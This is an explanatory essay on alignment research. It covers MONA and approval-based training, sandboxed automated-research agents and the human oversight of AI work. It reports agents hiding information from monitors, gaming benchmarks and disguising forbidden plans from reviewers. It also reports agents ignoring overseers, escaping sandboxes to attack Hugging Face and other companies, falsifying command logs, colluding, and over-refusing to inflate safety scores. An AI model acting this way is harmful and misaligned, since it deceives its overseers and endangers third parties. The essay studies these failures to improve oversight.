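Here $r_i$ is the immediate reward, and the sum is the reward the agent can expect from everything it will do afterwards. The discount $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count somewhat less. MONA drops the sum and puts a judgement in its place:

$$r_i^{I} + r_i^{A}$$

The first term is again the immediate reward, and the second is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's opinion of each step. If a step sets up a later trick and the overseer sees no reason to prefer it to an ordinary step, training does not favour it, even if the overseer does not recognise the trick.

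Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that action, whereas an agent under ordinary training has an incentive to control every later state and reward in the task. They count an agent as having an incentive to control something if controlling it could raise the reward that training assigns to the present action. The result holds because MONA excludes later rewards from the present action's score, so the agent cannot raise that score by influencing later events.

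Some incentives remain, including the incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. The theorem also concerns what training encourages, which can differ from what an agent does. A model could keep bad habits from earlier training, and it might carry out the first half of a trick by accident because that half looks good by itself. Farquhar and colleagues consider finding a trick by accident much less dangerous than searching for one, but they don't guarantee that such accidents won't happen.

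A MONA agent can do more than copy its overseer. If approval correctly measures how well an expert could finish the task after each possible action, a perfectly trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because it always picks the action that would leave the expert best placed. If approval is instead based on how well the best possible policy would finish the task, the agent learns that policy. Nobody has an overseer like that for research, so these results show only what the method allows in principle.

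### The test-writing experiment

The first of the three experiments imitates a developer who has no independent way to check code and relies on the agent to write the checks. The agent, Gemini 1.5 Flash, was trained on 649 simple Python exercises. An invented exercise, counting the primes in a list, can illustrate the real procedure.

The agent first reads the exercise and writes ten tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. A separate copy of the model, which does not change during training, scores the tests. A test earns 1 if its input is valid and its output correct, 0.3 if only one of those holds, and 0 otherwise. The grader's instructions include nothing about how well the tests cover the problem.

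The agent then sees the exercise again, together with the tests it wrote, and writes a program. The reward for this step is the share of those tests that the program passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. Farquhar and colleagues held back better tests for each exercise and used them only to measure how good the programs were.

The agent can easily cheat by writing ten tests that all use an empty list or a list without primes. These tests are correct, but the right answer to each is zero, so a program that always returns zero passes them all.

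In an invented example, the trivial program has 50 characters and earns a second-step reward of $1 - 0.10 = 0.90$. An honest program has 200 characters and passes nine of ten varied tests, so it earns $0.90 - 0.40 = 0.50$. Ordinary training credits the difference of 0.40 back to the step in which the agent wrote the tests. The grader might find the repetitive tests slightly odd and mark them 0.8 instead of 1, but the experiment gives that mark a weight of only 0.1, so the agent would lose 0.02. Under MONA, only the grader's mark affects the test-writing step, so even a small preference for varied tests is enough to give them the higher reward.

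The results followed this pattern in ten training runs per method. Agents trained in the ordinary way learned to write easy tests and scored well by their own measure but badly on held-out tests. MONA agents scored lower by their own measure but better on the held-out tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step, so the ordinary agents also had step-level supervision, but it did not stop them from hacking over several steps.

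Farquhar and colleagues told Gemini that it was a bad programmer who should write an incorrect solution, because it had already been trained so much on similar exercises that it had little room to improve. They think this instruction affected learning in subtle ways.

MONA's share of the credit is also debatable. In an interview for AXRP, Filan asked Lindner, a MONA co-author, why a MONA agent wouldn't write easy tests anyway, since easy tests are correct and earn full marks. Lindner answered that the grader probably also favoured fuller tests, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team never ran a version that rewarded correctness alone. Lindner argued that a grader with a vague dislike of repetitive tests is a fair model of a human overseer, who may sense that something is strange without knowing what. That seems reasonable, but it means the method needs an overseer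 with at least a slight preference for the honest step. If the overseer is indifferent, the outcome depends on the model's initial tendencies.

### Hidden nationality and a blocked camera

In the second experiment, an agent evades a monitor. The agent's task is to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan from the rewritten text alone. The monitor penalises any mention of nationality in that text. Farquhar and colleagues constructed the data so that the correct decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, while applicants' finances predicted the correct decision 70% of the time.

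Ordinary training produced agents that scored higher than is possible using finances alone, and the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The agents had learned to encode the applicant's nationality in the tone of their text. One agent described the finances of a Welsh teacher with almost no money left after expenses in favourable terms, but called for careful consideration of an English applicant with the same figures. When Farquhar and colleagues switched the nationality in the applications and changed nothing else, the ordinarily trained agents' scores fell sharply. MONA agents scored about as high as is possible without using nationality, and the switch did not affect their scores.

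The monitor had little effect in this experiment. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agents still hid the information in the tone. The researchers think the model was reluctant to mention nationality from the start. The experiment is therefore good evidence that removing later rewards prevents the hack, but only weak evidence about the value of approval.

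The experiment on longer tasks used Camera Dropbox, a small grid on which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. The agent is supposed to deliver one box, and a camera watching the hole ends the task when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view, it can deliver two boxes and collect the reward twice. The experiment varied the horizon, which is the number of future steps that training took into account. The agent delivered a single box with a horizon of one step, as in MONA, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long enough. When random errors were added to the approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with large errors some horizon gave good performance without hacking.

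A further experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. The agents tried various ways to signal to each other but never settled on one, so there was no hacking for MONA to prevent. The researchers attribute this to the training set-up.

### Why approval can't depend on what happened

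Approving an agent's step based on how the task later turns out can bring reward hacking back. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loans. They gave the rewritten application to a fixed decision-maker that was not itself in training, and used the quality of its decision as approval. The hack returned because the agent learned to convey the nationality through the tone of its text, and the decision-maker responded to it. Each step still counted only its own rewards, but the approval for the earlier step now depended on the later outcome.

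Approval must therefore depend on whether the plan looks good to the overseer beforehand. Training need not happen in real time, so the overseer can assess the plan thoroughly, for instance by commissioning a research project on a single step. This approval is given during training, and a person need not accept each step when the tool is later in use. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, ordered here from the safest to the least safe.

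| Source of approval | Effect |
|---|---|
| Overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves after this step | Agent learns only plans the overseer could carry out |
| Overseer predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | Overseer needs to see only why the step helps |
| Overseer asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Predictor may foresee that a trick will score well and rate it highly |
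| Overseer finishes the task, in simulation or in reality | Agent may nudge the overseer into completing a trick |
| Agent finishes the task in a simulator | Nearly ordinary training, except that tricks the simulator can't reproduce don't pay |
| Agent finishes the task in reality | Ordinary training |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it for the test-writing and loan experiments.

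### What MONA leaves out

MONA does not prevent tricks that take only one step. In the test-writing experiment, an agent could write a program that recognised each test input and returned the stored answer. Agents occasionally did this, though the length penalty discouraged it. Sycophancy is another example, since a flattering reply earns approval immediately. A MONA-trained research tool might therefore flatter a researcher about her hypothesis. MONA also does not address mistakes that the overseer shares.

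Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step tricks are easier to detect, provided the steps are small enough to evaluate. Whoever divides up the work therefore has to keep the steps small. If one step in the sycophancy project is a whole day of experiments, the agent could carry out within that step the same multi-step tricks that MONA is meant to prevent across steps. For a very capable agent, steps might have to be inconveniently short to be safe.

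A tool supervised on its steps would also miss some good ideas. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, that experts first took for a blunder and later judged to be brilliant. A MONA-trained program would probably not have learned that move, because no overseer would have approved it. Likewise, a research tool trained this way would tend not to propose an experiment whose point its overseer can't see. This limit is part of what makes the tool predictable. We don't know how many useful discoveries it would lose, because none of the experiments involved research.

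Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, because they thought monitoring was enough while people could still detect and patch most reward hacking. But they warned against using a monitor's verdicts as a reward in ordinary training. For example, an agent trained to make money might start sending out malicious code that a scanner catches. If training then penalised the agent for each alarm, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner missed it. The loan agents did roughly this. Training research agents against the same monitor that checks their code carries the same risk.

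### A learned overseer in place of an ideal one

In Camera Dropbox, the researchers calculated approval from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the overseer knew the right answer in advance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) examines what happens with a more realistic overseer. Heath is an independent researcher, and the work has not been peer reviewed.

Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. Ordinary training ended with hacking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%, while MONA with the ideal overseer produced no hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour. Heath did not rerun this training, but did rerun a simpler version of the experiment that calculates the best policy directly.

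The new part replaces the ideal overseer with two simple classifiers. One estimates the probability that a step is part of intended behaviour, and the other estimates the probability that it is part of hacking. The difference between them serves as approval. In the best of these runs, Heath observed no hacking, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

Heath attributes the low figure to under-optimisation, or too little training. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and the agent mostly failed at the task rather than cheating. Heath acknowledges that the classifiers' approval may instead have been too noisy to teach the agent anything. None of the runs with learned overseers returned to heavy hacking, but under either explanation this is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole won't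 manage to block the camera first. Training with the ideal overseer for the same 1,536 steps would help to separate the explanations. If that agent also succeeded about a tenth of the time, the short training would explain the low figure.

Most of the configurations had only one run, so the 11.9% figure could easily change. However long the training runs, a classifier needs examples of hacking to learn to recognise it, but MONA's main attraction is that it should work when the overseer can't recognise any.

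### Would the effort be better spent on outcomes?

Judging steps takes expert time that could be spent defining a good result more carefully. The test-writing experiment gives this objection some support. The reward went wrong because it depended on tests the agent had written, yet the researchers had ten to twenty good tests for every exercise. If they had scored the programs on those, writing easy tests would have earned the agent nothing extra, and nobody would have needed to approve a step. Chen and colleagues put their effort into the benchmarks and the scoring.

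Step approval also asks overseers to foresee how unfinished work will turn out, which is difficult. Judging the finished work may be easier. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy, a fault MONA can't fix, by showing overseers the simulated consequences of an AI's advice before they rate it. Emadi cites a 2025 result by Jia and colleagues that supervising steps and supervising results are polynomially equivalent under standard assumptions, meaning roughly that neither needs vastly more data than the other, but argues that long chains of steps break those assumptions.

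Filan put to Lindner an older argument by Ngo that overseers may be unable to avoid judging outcomes. An overseer decides whether to approve the first paragraph of a book by imagining the finished book. If she would be pleased with a book that was in fact propaganda, she will reward its opening, even if the AI is trained to pursue only immediate approval. Her mistaken idea of a good result therefore distorts her approval of individual steps, as it would distort rewards based on outcomes.

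The objection is weaker where an agent can influence the measure, or where no good measure exists. In Heath's example of automated science, rewarding statistically significant findings encourages the agent to collect data selectively and stop when the numbers look right, while rewarding only adherence to a preregistered plan may prevent it from discovering anything. In the sycophancy project, researchers can keep the benchmark questions out of the agent's reach, so improving the questions is probably a better use of their time there than marking steps. But no benchmark establishes how candid the model will be after release, so they have to judge the reasoning for that part of the work.

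## What can agents confined to a sandbox discover, and how do they misbehave?

Putting an agent in a sandbox is one way to keep benchmark questions out of its reach. People decide which data it gets, how much computing it can use and what counts as a good result, and a separate program scores the results. Within those limits, the agent can read earlier papers, try a small test before a large one or drop an idea after an hour without anyone approving each step.

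Sandboxed agents suit questions that a program can score, because they can then work through hundreds of ideas without waiting for a person. Anthropic tried them on alignment research in two studies, published in April and August 2026.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, imitates that situation with two language models. The main task is to judge which of two chat replies people would prefer. A small model with half a billion parameters teaches a larger one with four billion by labeling its training examples, often wrongly. The researcher has to get the larger model to outperform its teacher without seeing the correct labels.

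The score is the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{a - a_{\text{weak}}}{a_{\text{strong}} - a_{\text{weak}}}$$

Here $a$ is the student's accuracy under the method being tested, $a_{\text{weak}}$ is the teacher's accuracy, and $a_{\text{strong}}$ is the same student's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a method that brings the student to 70% has a PGR of 0.5.

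Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods, and their best PGR was 0.23, which would be 64.6% accuracy in the invented example. The nine agents reached 0.97, which would be 79.4%. They took five days and a combined 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The two people worked eight-hour days for a week, about 112 hours in total, which was a seventh of the agents' time. They were also tuning known methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so they could tune against what was meant to be a final test. This probably explains some of the gap between the humans' 0.23 and the agents' 0.97.

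The agents' ideas were still real ideas. One of them, with a PGR of 0.78, uses the fact that the teacher is more reliable on some examples than on others. It estimates how often the teacher errs on each kind of example, measures which answer the untrained student leans towards, and combines the two by Bayes' rule. Say the teacher prefers reply A on a kind of example where it is right 70% of the time, but the student alone gives A only a 20% chance. The combined probability of A is

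$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.8} \approx 37\%$$

so the method trains the student towards B. It then repeats the estimate using the trained student's answers.

Wen and colleagues had expected several of the successful directions to fail. They could understand all of the methods they describe, and they report that understanding and verifying these methods took far less time than coming up with them would have. That is encouraging for the pace of research, though it is the impression of people who knew the problem very well.

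### What carried over to other tasks

Wen and colleagues applied two of the methods that agents had found on chat data to judging mathematical answers and computer programs, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which Anthropic points out was still double the best human-tuned result. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for programs than for mathematics.

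Wen and colleagues also tried the Bayesian method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score on a held-out helpfulness test by half a point, which is within the noise. (Anthropic's summary calls the Bayesian method the agents' most effective, although the paper lists another with a PGR of 0.93.) Sonnet's leanings were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured those leanings too crudely, because they asked the model for a single-letter choice without letting it reason first.

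One failed trial of one idea doesn't show that discoveries made in a sandbox won't work outside it. But it was the study's only trial at that scale, and the failure on code had a similar cause. In both cases, the method depended on something the student already did well, which was missing in the new setting.

### Ten alignment failures

The sycophancy project comes from the August study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, also published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The study covers ten faults in open models of about two to seven billion parameters. In each run, four agents first survey the literature and write short guides to reproducing earlier methods. Five research agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.8, then work on the same fault in parallel.

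An agent reads the survey and a shared leaderboard, ranks a few ideas and writes its mini-paper on the best one. A monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and rejects any method that uses benchmark data or copies a stronger model. A further check rejects code that does something materially different from what the paper describes. Once both approve, the code trains the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate evaluator returns the scores. The agent posts its result for the others to see, then starts a fresh session with a file of notes on what it has already tried. The cycle continues for up to 48 hours.

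The agents know which benchmarks they are trying to improve but never see the questions. For each fault, one more benchmark is held out entirely. Its data is stored under a separate user account, and the operating system blocks the agents from reading it, so the isolation doesn't depend on their good behaviour.

The following table gives the share of the gap to a perfect score that the best method closed on each set of benchmarks.

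| Alignment failure | Behaviour to correct | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting a proxy for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Stating known falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in the data being processed | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape the text | 60% |
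| Privacy violation | Revealing or acting on personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Making claims that the given source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without the knowledge to do so | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's false belief | 26% |

On the hidden benchmarks, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. Chen and colleagues then used those benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to test on larger models and with Petri. In Petri, one AI system invents a scenario and talks to the model for up to five turns to try to provoke the fault. The chosen methods beat the untrained model in almost every Petri comparison, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

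Moving up the leaderboard brought smaller and smaller improvements. On Petri's scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 8.7 for prompt injection. A method from the middle of the leaderboard lowered that to 2.5, and the winner lowered it to 2.1. For deception, the mid-ranked method did as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues looked at only four methods for each of two faults, so they treat these diminishing returns as a question for later work.

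Methods that agents developed on a single benchmark often worked poorly on others. Agents that worked on just one test of prompt injection found a method that closed 71% of the gap on that test, but it closed only 2% on a second test and widened the gap by 12% on a third. It did well on a fourth, which involved software tools. In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, the gains on one benchmark almost vanished on the three the agents hadn't worked on.

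The evidence that the methods preserve general ability is limited. With samples of 200 to 300 questions per test, the capability check catches only drops of more than roughly 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following fell in all ten winning runs, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse, but it could miss a ten-point loss, which a developer would want to know about.

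### How new were the discoveries?

Most of the agents' work refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods followed a 2023 paper in training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. The agents' contribution was how they produced those answers. In the winning method, they shifted the model's internal activations away from a direction associated with sycophancy, collected the less sycophantic answers that resulted, and trained the model to give such answers without the shift.

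Chen and colleagues tested how much this freedom mattered. When they restricted agents to ordinary fine-tuning but let them build any training data they liked, the best result on sycophancy fell from 26.4% to 4.5%. Allowing one other kind of training objective, which compares the model with a frozen copy of itself, raised it to 18.7%. Each version ran only once, on one fault, but the differences are large.

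In other runs, the agents' ideas had to pass a novelty check by another model. The results on the scored benchmarks were as good or better. In Petri's conversations, though, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

The human comparison used 30 ideas from 28 researchers. The researchers had worked in AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. They had up to eight hours per idea. The study's team then implemented each idea and trained the model three times with different random seeds.

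The researchers covered seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Beating it took the agents 6.4 hours on average (interval 1.9 to 10.9), or roughly $130 in model usage for five agents. On three of the seven, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the human ideas were easy to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours.

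The humans got one attempt each and never saw a score. First attempts at training a language model rarely work, and the agents' first attempts were often poor too. The agents' figure is also biased upward because it is the best of about 150 scores. If all the methods were equally good and the scoring noise had a standard deviation of three points, the best score would still be about eight points above the methods' true score. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

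The paper also acknowledges that its volunteers may not represent the strongest alignment researchers, who would have had more time and more reason to try hard. A fairer test would let each human and each agent run the same number of experiments, say ten, but nobody has reported such a test for these tasks.

### Larger models, and a version of Claude

Most of this work used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Chen and colleagues tested whether an agent could help align a more capable successor by giving Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model on a general capability index. The checkpoint had received some initial alignment training but little of what normally follows. The agent could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

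After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, closed 72%. The winning dataset had only about 2,400 examples.

That is impressive, but the agent was working directly on the audit that produced the 65%, while the production training had to cover much more than these ten faults. The study also didn't test whether the agent's improvements would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally go through.

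Runs on two other large models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, show how easily a safety score can mislead. Twelve agents worked on each model for a week, and they could raise its score by making it refuse more requests, including harmless ones. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this and rejected any version that refused too much. On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best acceptable version scored 21.6, while the highest-scoring version rejected for over-refusal scored 48.0.

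### Cheating in the two Anthropic studies

The over-refusing models broke no instruction to stay within the rules, but some agents in the April study did, or at least made their scores meaningless. Some found accidental patterns in the mathematics and coding data that revealed many of the correct labels, so they no longer needed the teacher. Others ran the programs they were supposed to judge, trained many near-identical models and kept whichever happened to score best, or used the scoring server's feedback to work out a few of the hidden answers.

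The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they patched the environment, the agents found more. Capping submissions helped only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours. With looser caps, the agents rationed their submissions and used the same hacks.

Wen and colleagues detected the hacks and disqualified the entries. They had picked the chat data for the main experiment because it was harder to game. However, some methods built on accidental patterns also succeeded on test data from a different source, because it contained the same patterns. Testing on new questions from the same field may therefore miss the problem, so Wen and colleagues recommend using entirely different datasets.

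The August study closed some of these routes by requiring agents to submit a trained model instead of a list of answers, and to get their code approved first. After each run, another monitor reviewed the full record of the agents' actions and written reasoning. It flagged cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%.

In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model and hoped for a better score. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model" in its reasoning. In ten cases, the agent used training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one group. Resubmission is tempting because leaderboards keep the highest score. With the three-point noise assumed earlier, the best of ten identical submissions would score nearly five points too high on average. Only one of the 39 cases reached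 the top three on its leaderboard, and Chen and colleagues reported none of them as a winning method.

The 2.4% figure covers only the cheating that the monitor caught, not all cheating by such agents. The monitor relied partly on agents writing down what they were doing, and Chen and colleagues observe that their agents weren't trying hard to hide. The figure also comes from tasks with well-built scoring, and in a less tidy setting the same habits can dominate a run.

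### Three runs at Arcadia Impact

The alignment team at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, gave groups of four to six Claude agents a task and a metric, let them work for about 16 hours, and then studied the logs. Each run produced a couple of hundred submissions. The team also paused during the runs to question agents. It copied an agent's conversation, asked the copy what its goal was and whether it would behave differently without a competition, and had another model rate how well the answer and the agent's conduct matched the researcher's intention.

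In one run, the agents had to teach a model bundles of invented concepts without making it less coherent. The scores rose steadily, and the researcher, who knew the task well, thought the run had gone fine. But the team learned from check-ins that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a rival, another had begun tuning its work directly to the held-out test, and a third had made more than ten near-duplicate submissions in a row because it considered the score mostly noise. When asked, the third agent said it would have stopped much sooner without the leaderboard.

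In another run, the agents had to build a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive later fine-tuning. The metric was accidentally so easy that they reached its maximum at once. They then built harder tests, improved their methods against those, and ended with a correct and useful result. This was the team's most successful run by far, and a repeat with one fewer agent went much the same way. The team thinks the run succeeded because the agents could no longer chase the score. That is plausible, but this was only one task, and agents may simply be good at it.

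In the run that went badly, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that Claude's opinions had taken over the AI safety community. Language models graded the drafts so inconsistently that the same text could get 5.75 or 3.0. The agents soon noticed and kept resubmitting the post in the hope of a lucky grade, so it had hardly changed after about 150 submissions.

The team stepped in several times, asking the agents to try something new, changing the scoring weights and supplying a draft by a human researcher. Each time the agents made a small adjustment, saw no improvement and went back to resubmitting. They put their original instruction to maximise the score ahead of the later requests. The team concedes that asking for evidence on one side of a question may itself have encouraged bad behaviour.

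A longer repeat with a different Claude model and no interventions ended the same way. Still, the researcher had been wrong to write the run off completely, because one agent restarted with a fresh memory and began collecting real data from a forum. It went back to chasing the score when it lost first place on the leaderboard.

These runs are hard to judge. The researcher missed cheating in a good run and real work in a bad one. The agents' own reports also became harder to follow over time, with titles so full of private jargon that an outsider could understand little of them. But repeated runs tended to end in the same strategies and the same failures, so a short trial run might show overseers how a longer one will go wrong.

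### The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In the cases so far, the agents' misbehaviour spoiled results or threatened to, but it harmed nobody outside because the sandboxes held. A sandbox can also fail when the agent does exactly what its task asks, so conduct and containment need separate checks. Both went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Each agent was supposed to work alone without the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a shared internal service, used the service to exchange messages, and got onto the internet. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Most of this activity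 came from an internal research model.

OpenAI also invited Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt to investigate as outsiders. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they counted roughly 1,200 agents on the improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

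Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had found an illegitimate way to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

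Some agents refused to join the attack once they saw what the others were doing. Others noted that it was probably unauthorised but went ahead. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead, as if that agent could give permission.

Wijk and colleagues had six days on OpenAI's premises and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact their report, but they say they disclosed any redaction important to their conclusions. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had made the record show a different command from the one it ran, always on a small scale, which matters to anyone who relies on logs.

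OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training. During a run that contributed to the main model, attempts to probe the environment's limits became more frequent, and training then reinforced them. The problem also occurred outside hacking exercises. An agent asked to recreate a software package broke through its testing interface, copied the original and received a high reward.

Staff had a warning in late May, when they saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. When the shared service failed in early July, the people who repaired it didn't know what those observations meant, and testing resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports, citing the company's technical account, that the agents had also got into other outside companies' environments.

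During these tests, OpenAI was not running the monitors it uses to read models' reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate may be right, but OpenAI improved the monitors with knowledge of this incident, and a monitor usually does well on the case used to improve it. OpenAI now requires such monitoring when models this capable use tools in training or tests. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

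### Claude models on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents found among 141,006 test runs. The Claude models had internet access without breaking out of the test environment, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the environment, had left it connected. The models' instructions said they had no internet access. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident that the original search had missed.

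| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company whose name matched the fictional target's, and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's database | Repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation |
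| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

Anthropic first described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. The models had reason to think that everything they could reach was part of the exercise, and the newest of the first three had stopped on its own. Anthropic's September assessment is less reassuring. When investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. When they replayed the internal model's run from different points, it continued the attack more often than not, so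 its decision to stop may have been luck.

The company now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness in pursuit of a task. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did similar things about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure what the 30% implies for real settings, because the newer models always correctly described the environment as simulated before acting.

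The biased reasoning would also have caused a new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, to miss the Mythos 5 incident. The model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led the monitor to conclude that nobody was at risk. Anthropic's live blocking monitors did catch this behaviour in tests. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents independently.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions. This case differs from a containment failure because there was no barrier, and the overseers were relying on the model to stay within its task.

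### What this means for a research sandbox

All of these models were told to hack and lacked the usual safeguards of a released product. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. An agent that fine-tunes small models for sycophancy has much less reason to attack anyone, but it may share the conditions that mattered at OpenAI, where agents had a score to raise, tasks that might have no honest solution, and a common service through which they could reach one another. Both Anthropic studies deliberately give their agents a shared forum, and the August study also lets them search the web.

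Cutting off the web might not hurt performance much. When Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy run without internet access but with a literature review prepared in advance, the agents closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 23.3% in the unrestricted run. Without the forum they closed only 17.1%. These were single runs, and repeated runs differ by more than that, so we can't conclude that isolation leaves performance intact. Still, the results give designers little reason to leave the web connected by default.

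## What does a person's direction or approval of each step buy, and what does it cost?

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, but the agent still decides what to do inside it. Having a person approve each step gives people some of those decisions. A person can also direct the work in advance by choosing the agent's problem, its general approach or the exact procedure. Approval and direction both take time from people who understand the research, and they are already short of it.

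### Four forms of delegation

In the sycophancy project, a researcher could approve the agent's plan for the conversations it will write, the training method and the tests. She could instead approve every action, down to each command the agent runs. She could save time by approving only steps that are expensive or hard to undo, such as booking eight graphics processors overnight or deleting a shared copy of the model. Or she could let the agent work, watch its log and interrupt when something looks wrong.

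| Form | What the person judges | How often it stops the work | What can get past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving a plan | The intended method as a whole | Once per plan | Departures from the plan, and mistakes in carrying it out |
| Approving each action | One command or edit at a time | Constantly | Harm that only several actions together produce, and anything accepted unread |
| Approving costly or irreversible actions | Whatever a rule or classifier picks out | A few times per run | Harmful steps that the rule treats as routine |
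| Watching, with the power to interrupt | Work in progress | Only when the person steps in | Damage done before anyone reacts |

The power to interrupt an agent also depends on the agent following instructions afterwards, and the agents in Arcadia Impact's worst run did not.

### Christiano's approval-directed agents

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a more ambitious use of approval in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines $V(a)$ as the extent to which the operator would consider action $a$ good on reflection. Arthur then chooses

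$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[V(a)]$$

An approval-directed agent chooses the actions its overseer would approve of, whereas a goal-directed agent chooses actions by their consequences. In chess, the approval-directed agent makes the moves its overseer would think are good, even if better ones exist. An action has to look good to both the agent and the overseer, so the quality of the agent's decisions is limited by whichever of them has the weaker judgment.

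Christiano accepted this limit because he expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions carelessly, Arthur does careless work and somebody notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error from anyone who would correct it.

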